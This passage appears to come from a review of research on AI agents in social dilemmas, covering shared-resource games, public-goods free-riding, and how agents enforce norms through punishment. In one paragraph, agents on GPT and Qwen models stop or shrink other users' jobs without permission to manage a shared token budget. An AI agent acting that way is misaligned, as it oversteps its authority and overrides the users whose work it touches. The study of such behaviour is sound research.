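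The households together need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only how quickly the reserve refilled, from a peak of 13.75 kWh per round down to 9.17. They ran GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in separate groups, ten times per setting.

All three models kept the reserve very near or above the half-full level as long as the peak refill could cover 11 kWh. When it could not, all three drew too much. At the slowest refill, the average shortfall over 24 rounds was between 39 and 58 per cent of the half-full level, depending on the model. The agents could have avoided this by switching off some of their demand or putting more of their daytime surplus into the reserve.

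To see how much of the damage came from self-interest, the researchers calculated two ideal strategies, one that benefited all four households together and one in which each household looked after only itself. Both preserved the reserve when each round of delay reduced the value of later supply by 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the selfish households ran the reserve down about as far as the language agents did at the slowest refill rate.

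In this game, self-interested households drained the reserve only if they also cared little about later rounds. The language agents behaved as if they were impatient, although their instructions told them to think about the whole game. They may have discounted the future, but agents that failed to foresee the consequences would have behaved the same way. The calculated households also had an advantage, because their strategies came from the exact equations of the reserve.

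The planner in this study is a mathematical calculation, so it shows that saving the reserve was possible, but not that a single language agent would have done so.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, made the missing comparison, though with a different kind of resource. They had a single language agent act for all users of a shared resource, then gave each user a separate agent running on the same model. Only some teams of separate agents could send messages.

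In the main environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Each researcher has a list of jobs, and the budget is too small for all of them. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The agents have to judge from their users' descriptions which jobs matter most. Paliskara and colleagues scored each group by the value of the jobs it finished, as a percentage of the best possible result.

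| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

The same model therefore did at least twice as well when it served everyone. Single agents also outperformed teams in three other environments. When four agents had to merge software fixes before a deadline, teams that could communicate achieved about 80 per cent of the best possible value, while single agents achieved about 92 per cent. Teams also did worse at booking urgent patients into a full clinic and at respecting one person's request in a group order or booking.

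These results show a group failing where a single agent does better, but they are not a tragedy of the commons like Harvest or GovSim. The token budget does not grow back, so agents cannot ruin future supply by using it too quickly. Much of the problem was that agents did too little. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Larger teams also used more of the budget on jobs they never finished, and this was the factor most strongly associated with their lower scores. The single agent did better than the group but did not always do well, since Sonnet 5 alone reached only a third of the possible value.

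The comparison also changes several things at once. A single agent sees every user's request and has no reason to favour one over another, whereas separate agents have different goals and must learn about the other requests through messages. The gap could come from conflicting interests, missing information or uncertainty about who should act.

Further tests point towards the last of these, at least for the token budget. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than the single agent, even though each user still had a separate agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions on booking patients raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the original single agent's 84.3. These results suggest that separate agents with separate users could do well once they knew what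 to do.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often managed the budget by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per session. Sessions with these takeovers usually scored higher than sessions of the same scenario without them, but Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that the takeovers caused the higher scores. Shooting rivals in Harvest also eased the pressure on a shared resource.

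A group can even waste a resource when every agent would gain by behaving differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two computer servers. In one test, nine agents each had a job left and one round to finish it. The first server could handle six jobs and the second two. A delayed report still listed the first server as out of service, but the agents had just learned that it was working again.

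In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 in which agents knew that the recovery would last, all nine agents chose the first server, so six jobs succeeded, three failed, and the second server went unused. If the other eight agents choose the first server, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at the second. Switching would therefore help both that agent and the group, which makes this a coordination failure rather than a social dilemma. All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused after learning of the recovery.

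The reinforcement learners of Danassis and colleagues solved a similar problem with a shared sequence of numbers, because each trained separately and could learn its own response to each number. Copies of one language model, however, tend to react to the same number in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues gave their agents numbers without explaining how to use them. Groups running on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread their requests more evenly and finished more jobs when each agent received a different number than when all received the same one.

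## Free-riding on a public good

An agent can harm its group by taking too much from a fishery or by leaving necessary work to others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built the grid game Cleanup to study the second failure in reinforcement learners, and their selfish learners did badly at it. Results for language agents in public-goods games are more divided, with some models contributing nearly everything they have and others almost nothing.

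### How Cleanup works

Five agents share a map with an apple field on one side and a river on the other. Each apple is worth 1 point. Waste keeps appearing in the river until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level of waste they don't grow at all. Each episode starts just past that level, so no agent can earn points until one of them cleans the river.

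Every agent has a beam that removes waste at short range. Cleaning earns no points, and the river is too far from the field for an agent to clean and pick apples at the same time. A second beam fines another agent 50 points and takes 1 point from the agent that uses it.

If nobody cleans in Cleanup, every agent gets nothing, whereas players in the token version of a public-goods game keep their endowments even if nobody contributes. An agent surrounded by free-riders in Cleanup may therefore gain by cleaning a little and then going to pick what grows. The temptation to free-ride arises once others are doing enough of the cleaning, while in the token game it is always there. These differences affect any comparison of the two games.

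To check that Cleanup is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues took the cleaning beam away from some agents and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward, which encouraged them to clean. They trained both types and compared payoffs in groups with different mixes of the two. Everyone did better when all cooperated than when all defected, but an agent could gain by leaving the cleaning to others.

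Five agents that learned only from their own rewards failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either Cleanup or Harvest. Hughes and colleagues point to two obstacles: several agents have to change their behaviour together, and each has to link its actions to much later consequences. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans gets no reward until apples have grown and it has walked back to the field, and by then others may have eaten them.

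### Disliking being ahead and disliking being behind

Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents were learning to maximise. They adapted a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. At each step *t*, agent *i* receives

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0)$$

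$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward from apples and fines, and *e* is a running total in which older rewards fade at a rate set by γ and λ. Agents are compared on running totals because they pick apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. The weight α (unrelated to the multiplier in the token game) sets how much an agent dislikes being behind the others, and β sets how much it dislikes being ahead.

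The best results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. If the leader is penalized for being ahead, it loses 0.4 points at every step until the gap closes. If one of the others is penalized for being behind, it loses 10 points per step, far more than the reward for an apple.

Hughes and colleagues tested the two dislikes separately, with opposite results in the two games.

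| Added to the reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead | Large improvement | Small improvement |
| Dislike of being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one such agent in five |

In Cleanup, an agent that has eaten more apples than its neighbours can shrink the gap by cleaning, because cleaning makes more apples grow for them to eat. When all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them regularly removed large amounts of waste. In Harvest, the same dislike gives a much less reliable signal, because the gap depends on where the apples happen to be.

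An agent that dislikes being behind can close the gap by fining whoever is ahead. In Harvest, an agent is fined when and where it overeats, so it learns restraint. This improved the outcome, but the group lost much of its reward to the fines. In Cleanup, a fine may discourage an agent's current behaviour, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

Both dislikes stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed the added term. This suggests that they work by turning a distant loss to the group into an immediate loss to the agent, rather than by making agents better at foreseeing the distant loss. Dislike of being ahead also helps only if it is common in the group, because others can easily exploit agents that have it.

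### Selfish learners since 2018

Wei and colleagues, whose two selfish agents stripped the apples in Harvest, also trained pairs of agents in Cleanup. They called an agent a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode, and a free-rider otherwise. All ten selfish pairs ended up with one of each, both in the ordinary game and in a harder version where the cleaning beam failed half the time. In the harder version, the equality score was 0.34, which means that one of the two agents took about 83 per cent of the reward.

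The cleaner probably kept working because neither agent would have had any apples otherwise. A selfish pair therefore provides some of the public good, but too little. In the harder game, pairs that were also rewarded for the partner's returns and for equality between the two agents collected about two and a half times as much as selfish pairs, and both agents cleaned in nine out of ten runs.

However, a division of labour does not prove that agents are selfish. Wei and colleagues also trained pairs on the average of both agents' rewards, so each agent had the same stake in the total. These pairs still split into one cleaner and one non-cleaner in every run. Adding a dislike of inequality, as Hughes and colleagues had done, produced two cleaners in only two or three runs out of ten.

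More recent evidence on selfish learners is partial. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents in Cleanup and varied how much weight each gave to the others' returns. The group harvested most at a weight of 0.7. It harvested less at 0.2, where Xu and colleagues say the nearly selfish agents were less inclined to coordinate their cleaning, and it did worst when agents gave the others as much weight as themselves. They did not train a fully selfish group, their episodes lasted only 100 steps, and apples grew back fast enough that seven agents barely strained the supply.

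### Seven language agents and two groups

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents, all running on the same model, play a 15-round game. Each round, the agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without, then contribute to their group's pot. Members of the group with sanctions see one another's contributions and can spend up to 20 further tokens on rewards or punishments. Each token spent gives the recipient 1 token as a reward or takes away 3 as a punishment.

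Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. They compared four ordinary language models with several reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Most models played five complete games, but o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting played only one each because of the cost.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
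|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 |

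The four ordinary models never free-rode, and Llama-3.3-70B matched the human level of giving, but o1-mini free-rode in more than two-thirds of its choices. The paper's title calls reasoning models free-riders, which fits some of them better than others. At its medium setting, o3-mini never free-rode by the 5-token standard, though it gave only about half its endowment. Its average contribution rose with each step up in reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, although the last figure comes from one game.

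The groups followed four courses over the 15 rounds:

- **Rising cooperation.** The four ordinary models established high contributions and kept them up, mostly in the sanctioning group.
- **Falling cooperation.** Agents running on o1-mini left the sanctioning group and gave less and less, until their contributions collapsed to zero.
- **No change.** At the low and medium settings, o3-mini agents stuck to a fixed amount, typically around 10 tokens, whatever happened.
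- **Instability.** Agents running on o1-preview and on o3-mini at the high setting swung between giving and withholding.

The evidence for the unstable pattern comes only from the two models that played one game each, so the pattern may be specific to those two games.

All the other models also preferred rewards to punishments, though some less strongly than Llama. Agents running on o3-mini at the high setting still earned 36.95 tokens per round on average, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned. Punishments must account for the loss, because contributions always raise the group's total and a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. GPT-4o agents contributed about 5 tokens less than Llama agents but hardly punished, and they earned the most of any model, 48.07 tokens per round.

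Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the agents' written reasons. Agents running on models whose cooperation rose cited the benefits of cooperation in 91.5 per cent of their contribution decisions, compared with 28.1 per cent for o1-mini. Agents running on o1-mini cited game-theoretic self-interest in 35.9 per cent of decisions and openly justified free-riding in 28.3 per cent. The reasons fit the behaviour but may not have caused it.

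To see whether the contrast depended on the payoffs, the researchers varied them for the most and least generous models. The first row below averages five games, and every other row comes from a single game.

| Version of the game | Llama-3.3-70B: share contributed | o1-mini: share contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.5% | 26.9% |
| Pot multiplied by 1.2 instead of 1.6 | 93.7% | 19.8% |
| Pot multiplied by 2.5 | 94.0% | 7.1% |
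| Punishment takes 1 token instead of 3 | 94.0% | 30.7% |
| Punishment costs the giver 3 tokens instead of 1 | 92.3% | 16.7% |
| Endowment of 10 tokens | 94.7% | 49.6% |
| Endowment of 40 tokens | 85.8% | 15.1% |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed heavily throughout. The o1-mini agents always gave much less, but they did not respond to the payoffs as careful calculation would suggest. They gave less at a multiplier of 2.5 than at 1.2, even though the higher multiplier returns more of each token to the giver (0.36 compared with 0.17, if all seven agents share one pot). They also gave 5 or 6 tokens whether they had 10, 20 or 40 to spend. When the researchers retold the game as a story about a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent, again in one game.

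### Does reasoning reduce giving?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) varied how much a single model reasoned. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing GPT-4o with o1-mini, which also differ in training. In their public-goods game, four players start with 100 points each and give all or nothing. The pot is doubled and split equally, so a player who gives 100 points gets 50 of them back.

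Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o gave its points in 96 of 100 one-off games when it answered directly. When it first wrote out five or six steps of reasoning, the rate of giving fell by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it gave in only 33 per cent of games. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut the rate by 57.7 per cent.

These tests keep the model the same, so they are better evidence than comparisons of different models. They may still overstate the effect of reasoning itself. In one trial that Li and Shirado describe, the last reasoning step GPT-4o generated was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so the reasoning had a selfish aim built in. A request to reconsider can also suggest that the first answer was wrong.

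Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of commercially available models, again in 100 one-off games each.

| Ordinary model | Gave | Reasoning counterpart | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100% | Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 2% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 99% | The same model with extended thinking | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |

Giving fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. The drop was smallest in the Claude pair, which is the cleanest comparison because Li and Shirado only switched on a thinking mode in the same model. DeepSeek-V3 gave little even without extended reasoning. Yet it never free-rode in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where it could give any amount, played repeatedly and usually joined the group with sanctions. A model's generosity in one public-goods game therefore doesn't reliably predict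 its generosity in another.

Li and Shirado also tested groups of four over ten rounds, using every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, without telling the agents how long the game would last. All-GPT-4o groups kept giving and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups gave about a fifth of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. The GPT-4o agents then gave less as the rounds went on, and the o1 agents gave somewhat more. In groups with two of each, the rate of giving started at 57.5 per cent and settled below 50.

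### Newer models

Later results do not support a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The cooperation figures come mainly from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma, so they are only indirect evidence about larger groups. In Affonso's version, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0.

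A model's cooperation was easier to predict from its developer than from its size, generation or reasoning ability. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over time, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Google's models became more cooperative, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most, at 71.5 per cent. Affonso also found that the ordinary and thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated at similar rates (28.5 and 26.5 per cent).

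The timing of defection is more informative than the averages. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through round nine of a ten-round game, then never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. It seems to work out when cooperation is worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds, where a purely self-interested player would defect.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to incentives. Reasoning models from the Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 families adjusted to their partner's strategy more than non-reasoning models did. Unlike the non-reasoning models, they also cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperating is best for both the individual and the pair. Reasoning may therefore make a model follow the payoffs more closely, which reduces giving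 in a one-off public-goods game but can support cooperation when the interaction continues or interests align.

Training could also lower contributions before a developer adds any extended reasoning. Li and Shirado suggest that ordinary models give readily because training on human feedback rewards helpful, prosocial answers. The results of *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation poorly. The study tested seven families of small open models at three stages: after the initial training on text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds.

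The table gives the share of choices in which models contributed to a public good. The first column shows how much of each contributed unit returns to the giver.

| Return to the giver | Text training only | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| 0.6 | 58.6% | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.4 | 57.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |

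Almost all of the fall came with fine-tuning on examples, before any training on preferences or rewards. The later models also gave less as giving became more expensive. The text-only models hardly reacted, which may mean they were not following the game very well, so their rate of near 57 per cent does not necessarily show that they were more public-spirited.

Self-interest is not a simple explanation for the low contributions either. The prompts put the chance of another round at 99 per cent, and in a game that is likely to continue, a player can lose more by ending mutual cooperation than it gains by defecting. Across six games with two choices each, showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by only about 1 percentage point before fine-tuning on examples, but by about 8 points after it and about 11 after the last stage of training. The trained models used the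 extra evidence about their partners in a way that left the group worse off.

### Large groups and the imitation of high earners

In reinforcement learning, strategies that earn more become more common, but this does not happen in small groups of agents that never retrain. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a process that makes higher-earning strategies more common.

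The researchers first asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They requested either a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 programs of each kind for each game. The programs then played without further calls to the model, which made groups of up to 256 practical.

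The public-goods game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, every player has one unit to keep or contribute to a pot, which then doubles. Players see only how many others contributed in the previous round. A typical collective program from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group does. A typical selfish program starts by keeping its unit and stops cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others contributed.

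Willis and colleagues ran every mixture of a model's collective and selfish programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. With Claude and GPT programs, welfare dropped sharply when the collective share fell to around 40 per cent. Groups of only GPT's selfish programs contributed almost nothing. Welfare stayed fairly high in groups of only Gemini's selfish programs, largely because more of them started by contributing.

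The imitation experiment follows 512 simulated users, each with a choice of model and attitude:

1. The users' programs play in groups of 4 or, in a separate experiment, 64, until each has played four games.
2. Each user compares earnings with one other user picked at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50 per cent if they earned the same and rises to 73 per cent for the largest possible gap.
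3. Occasionally a user's model or attitude changes at random.
4. Anyone whose choice has changed draws a new program of that type, and the next generation begins.

After 2,000 generations, welfare averaged over 100 simulations was 65 per cent of the possible range in groups of 4, but 4 per cent in groups of 64. Because each contributed unit adds one unit to the group's total, these figures are also the share of choices in which agents contributed. In the large groups, 65 per cent of users had settled on GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish attitude and 11 per cent still chose a collective attitude, compared with 40 per cent who chose a collective attitude in the small groups. The outcome hardly changed when each program played 16 games per generation instead of four.

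Random grouping helps collective programs when groups are small. Within any group, a free-rider earns one unit more per round than a contributor, so contributors can earn more than free-riders overall only if they tend to be in groups with more contributors. If half the users are collective, a collective program in a group of 4 has a one-in-eight chance of being grouped only with other collective programs. In a group of 64 this practically never happens, and nearly every group has about the same mix as the whole population.

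The experiment cannot show how much of the drop in cooperation comes from group size alone, because the return on contributing also fell as groups grew. The pot doubles in groups of every size, so a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of 4 but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. A multiplier of 32 in the larger group would have kept the return at one half and separated the two effects.

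Imitation restores part of the selection pressure that reward supplies to reinforcement learners. In both cases, behaviour that benefits the individual spreads even if it leaves the group worse off, and no agent needs to arrive at free-riding by reasoning. The causes match only in part, however, because a reinforcement learner can discover actions that nobody programmed, whereas Willis and colleagues' users can only copy a setup that already exists. Also, half of the programs were selfish because the experimenters had asked for selfishness.

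Imitation also depends on relative earnings, so a user whose program free-rides can gain imitators while everyone's earnings fall, as long as it earns more than the contributors. A selfish learner in Cleanup instead compares its reward with what it expected from its own experience, so it has a reason to clean when no one else does and the apples stop growing. Their rewards suggest that the selfish pairs Wei and colleagues trained always kept one cleaner for this reason. In the token game, by contrast, a lone contributor in a large group would have earned almost nothing from its own contribution.

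## Punishment, reward and exclusion

If a group makes free-riders lose more than they gain, contributing becomes the better choice even for a selfish agent. But punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, while everyone shares the benefit, so each agent would prefer to leave it to the others. This is the second-order dilemma, in which enforcement is itself a public good that agents can free-ride on.

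Suppose that in the token game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, six of the seven agents contribute all 20 of their tokens and the seventh contributes nothing. The free-rider ends the round with 15.4 more tokens than if it had also contributed 20. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the free-rider, so one contributor can cancel that gain by spending 6. If the free-rider then starts contributing 20 tokens, every other member receives about 4.6 more tokens per round. The punisher recovers its 6 tokens by the second of these rounds, but the other five contributors receive the same increase without spending anything on punishment.

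In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "second-order free riders" for agents that don't give up some of their own payoff to punish free-riders. Their example is a player that always cooperates, which contributes its full share to the public good but does nothing to make others contribute.

Agents can respond to overuse or free-riding in several ways, and the second-order dilemma is more severe for some than for others.

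| Response | What it does | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Lowers the target's payoff | Usually a fee or lost time |
| Reward | Raises a cooperator's payoff | Whatever the enforcer gives |
| Exclusion | Keeps the target away from the resource | Time and effort, but the enforcer may get the target's share |
| Restitution | Returns what the target took to the group or the victim | Often little, and a victim may come out ahead |
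| Spoken disapproval | Tells the target that others object | Almost nothing |

Experimenters can remove the dilemma by compensating the enforcer. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace of 18 language agents with and without such compensation. In one version, an agent can spend 1 unit to make any other agent lose 3, but gets nothing back. In another, the victim of a broken agreement pays 1 unit to file a complaint and receives 3 if the adjudicator finds the accused guilty, for a net gain of 2.

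When people punish, they often combine a penalty with a message. *Punish and Voice*, a public-goods experiment with people, tested penalties and messages separately and together, and found that punishment raised cooperation when it also signalled a norm. A reinforcement learner hit by a beam receives no explanation and has to learn from repeated hits what it did wrong.

### Practice on a pointless rule

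Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied how reinforcement learners come to enforce rules. Twelve agents trained, eight at a time, in a grid world with plenty of berries, each worth 4 points. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so the learning algorithm could hardly connect the loss with its cause.

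A rule against the poisonous berry can shorten this delay. When an agent ate a forbidden berry, the others immediately saw it change colour, although it could not see the change itself. They could then hit it with a beam, with these effects:

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that has broken a rule | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Agent that has not | −20 | −35 | −55 |

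Each justified punishment therefore lowers the group's total score by 20 points, about what a poisoned agent loses on seven berries. The rule is worth having only if it prevents enough poisoning to make up for those 20 points.

Köster and colleagues compared three versions of the game: one with no rules, one that forbade only the poisonous berry, and one that also forbade a harmless berry. Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, but agents with the rule against it did. After the early stages of training, agents with this rule also earned more as a group than agents without rules, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

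Adding the pointless rule raised the group's earnings further for a while. Of ten training periods, the fourth, fifth and sixth showed a significant advantage, but only the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons.

Their explanation is that agents learn to punish before they learn to obey, because an agent has no reason to obey a rule until others can reliably catch and hit offenders. Chasing and aiming are the same whichever berry the offender ate, so practice at enforcing one rule helps with enforcing another, but an agent must learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately. Groups with two forbidden berries had more offences early on, which gave their agents more practice at punishing. Once they punished well, they learned to avoid the poisonous berry faster. Later in training, these groups ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one.

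Differences between groups fit this account. Among the 15 groups that had only the useful rule, those that punished more in the early part of training spent less time poisoned in the next part (correlation −0.79). In groups that also had the pointless rule, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

To see what each agent had learned without the influence of a busy group, Köster and colleagues also took agents out of the group at different points in training and put each one in an otherwise empty room with a single object or agent for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with the pointless rule were quicker to hit an offender and avoided the poisonous berry more.

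The first version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), varied the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. The pointless rule tended to help more in larger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, though unevenly. Some groups with only the useful rule also went back to hitting innocent agents, which did not happen in groups with both rules.

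These results are weak evidence about whether selfish agents would punish others at a loss to themselves, because the game gives them 15 points for each justified hit. The game also has no commons to protect, since berries are abundant and an agent that eats poison harms only itself. The experiment does show that agents need practice to become good enforcers, which matters in any game where they punish by chasing and aiming rather than by choosing a number of tokens.

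### Learning what the group disapproves of

The game marked offenders for Köster and colleagues' agents. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that work out for themselves what their group punishes:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another, every agent in the group receives a record of what the possible punisher saw and whether it fired.
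2. Each agent trains a separate network on these records to predict whether the group would punish what the agent now sees.
3. An agent earns a bonus if it fires when its network predicts punishment. If it fires when the network does not, it pays a penalty, which in the main experiments was twice the bonus.
4. The agent also learns from its ordinary rewards, so it has a reason to avoid being hit.

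Early in training, the agents fire almost at random. If they happen to punish one kind of behaviour slightly more often than another, their networks learn the difference and the bonuses reinforce it. Soon most of the group punishes the same behaviour.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games where a group must agree on what work to do and then get its members to do it. In one, agents can replant berry patches in any of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. In the other, a variant of Cleanup, two kinds of pollution collect in the water, and apples grow only if the agents clean one kind more than the other. An agent's colour shows what work it did last, and grey usually means it has been eating instead of working.

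In both games, groups of these agents earned more than groups trained by the same method without the network and bonuses. On average, more than half the berry field ended up a single colour. The agents fired about as often as the comparison groups in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the gain came from whom they hit rather than from firing less.

A group can settle on a bad rule. If the agents happen to plant mostly blue berries early on, they may keep planting blue and punishing anyone who does not, even though every agent would prefer red or green.

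Further tests in the pollution game showed that the result depends on two design choices. The researchers normally stopped training each network after 50 million steps. When they let training continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that once the agents stop free-riding, the network gets no more examples of it and may forget that the group punishes free-riding. When each agent learned only from punishments it had seen itself, the group still did better than the comparison groups, but not as well as with public records.

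The bonus is essential to the design because it gives every agent a reason to punish when the group does. Vinitsky and colleagues describe it as an inner motive like those people have. Hughes and colleagues used a similar motive in 2018, when agents that disliked being behind fined whoever was ahead. In all these experiments, the designers built the willingness to enforce into the agents.

Wu and Silva gave their Harvest agents no reward for punishing. Each agent assigns reputations to the others by fixed rules. Eating one of the last two apples in view counts against an agent, and sparing such an apple when standing next to it counts in its favour. Firing the beam at an agent with a good reputation also counts against the shooter, but hitting one with a bad reputation doesn't change the shooter's reputation. Agents collected more than 110 apples each per episode with reputations, compared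 with about 50 without them.

The threat of punishment was probably not the main reason for the agents' restraint, although the result looks like a solution to the second-order dilemma. At every step, an agent's reward includes its own reputation, which ranges from −1 to 1. Over 1,000 steps, a perfect reputation would add 1,000 points, far more than the apples would. The agents also spent less time knocked out of play than agents without reputations, although they depleted the apples much less.

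Punishment was most accurate when every agent shared its opinions with the whole group, and these groups also collected the most apples. But their rewards were less equal than those in groups without reputations. Wu and Silva suggest that when everyone recognises an agent with a bad reputation, repeated time-outs may leave it little chance to improve its standing. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gain in sustainability without making rewards less equal.

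### Why language agents reward more than they punish

The language agents of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues all rewarded more than they punished, whereas people did the opposite. This could reflect a disposition to be pleasant, or rewarding might reduce an agent's own payoff less than punishing does in this game.

Rewards move tokens between agents, so the group loses nothing, and if two agents reward each other equally, neither of them loses anything. Each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total by 4 tokens. A group that already cooperates therefore loses fewer tokens in the sanctioning stage if its agents use rewards rather than punishment.

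Rewards are a more expensive way than punishment to get a free-rider to contribute. The free-rider gains 15.4 tokens by giving nothing. To outweigh that, the others would have to promise it 16 tokens in rewards, but threatening to spend 6 tokens on punishing it would be enough. They would also have to pay the rewards every round, whereas they would pay for punishment only if the threat failed.

Prices alone cannot explain why the agents differed from people, who played a game of the same design. The four ordinary models never free-rode, so the agents may have had fewer free-riders to punish, but that does not seem to explain the difference either. At its medium setting, o3-mini also never free-rode, yet it punished far more, relative to its rewards, than o1-preview, which free-rode in about half its choices in a single game.

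*Internal vs. External* (2026) provides some evidence that language agents are disposed against peer punishment. In 30 runs across three environments, agents discussed and proposed rules for their own group. They never proposed that an agent should give up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. In about half the runs they proposed penalties, but left the simulation or an overseer to carry them out.

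This fits a reluctance to punish in person, but it would also be a sensible choice for agents whose goal was strict enforcement. When the program imposes the penalty, no agent has to volunteer to give up part of its own payoff to punish another. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could deduct a large amount from an agent's payoff for giving a reward and almost nothing for giving a punishment, then see whether the agents behave differently.

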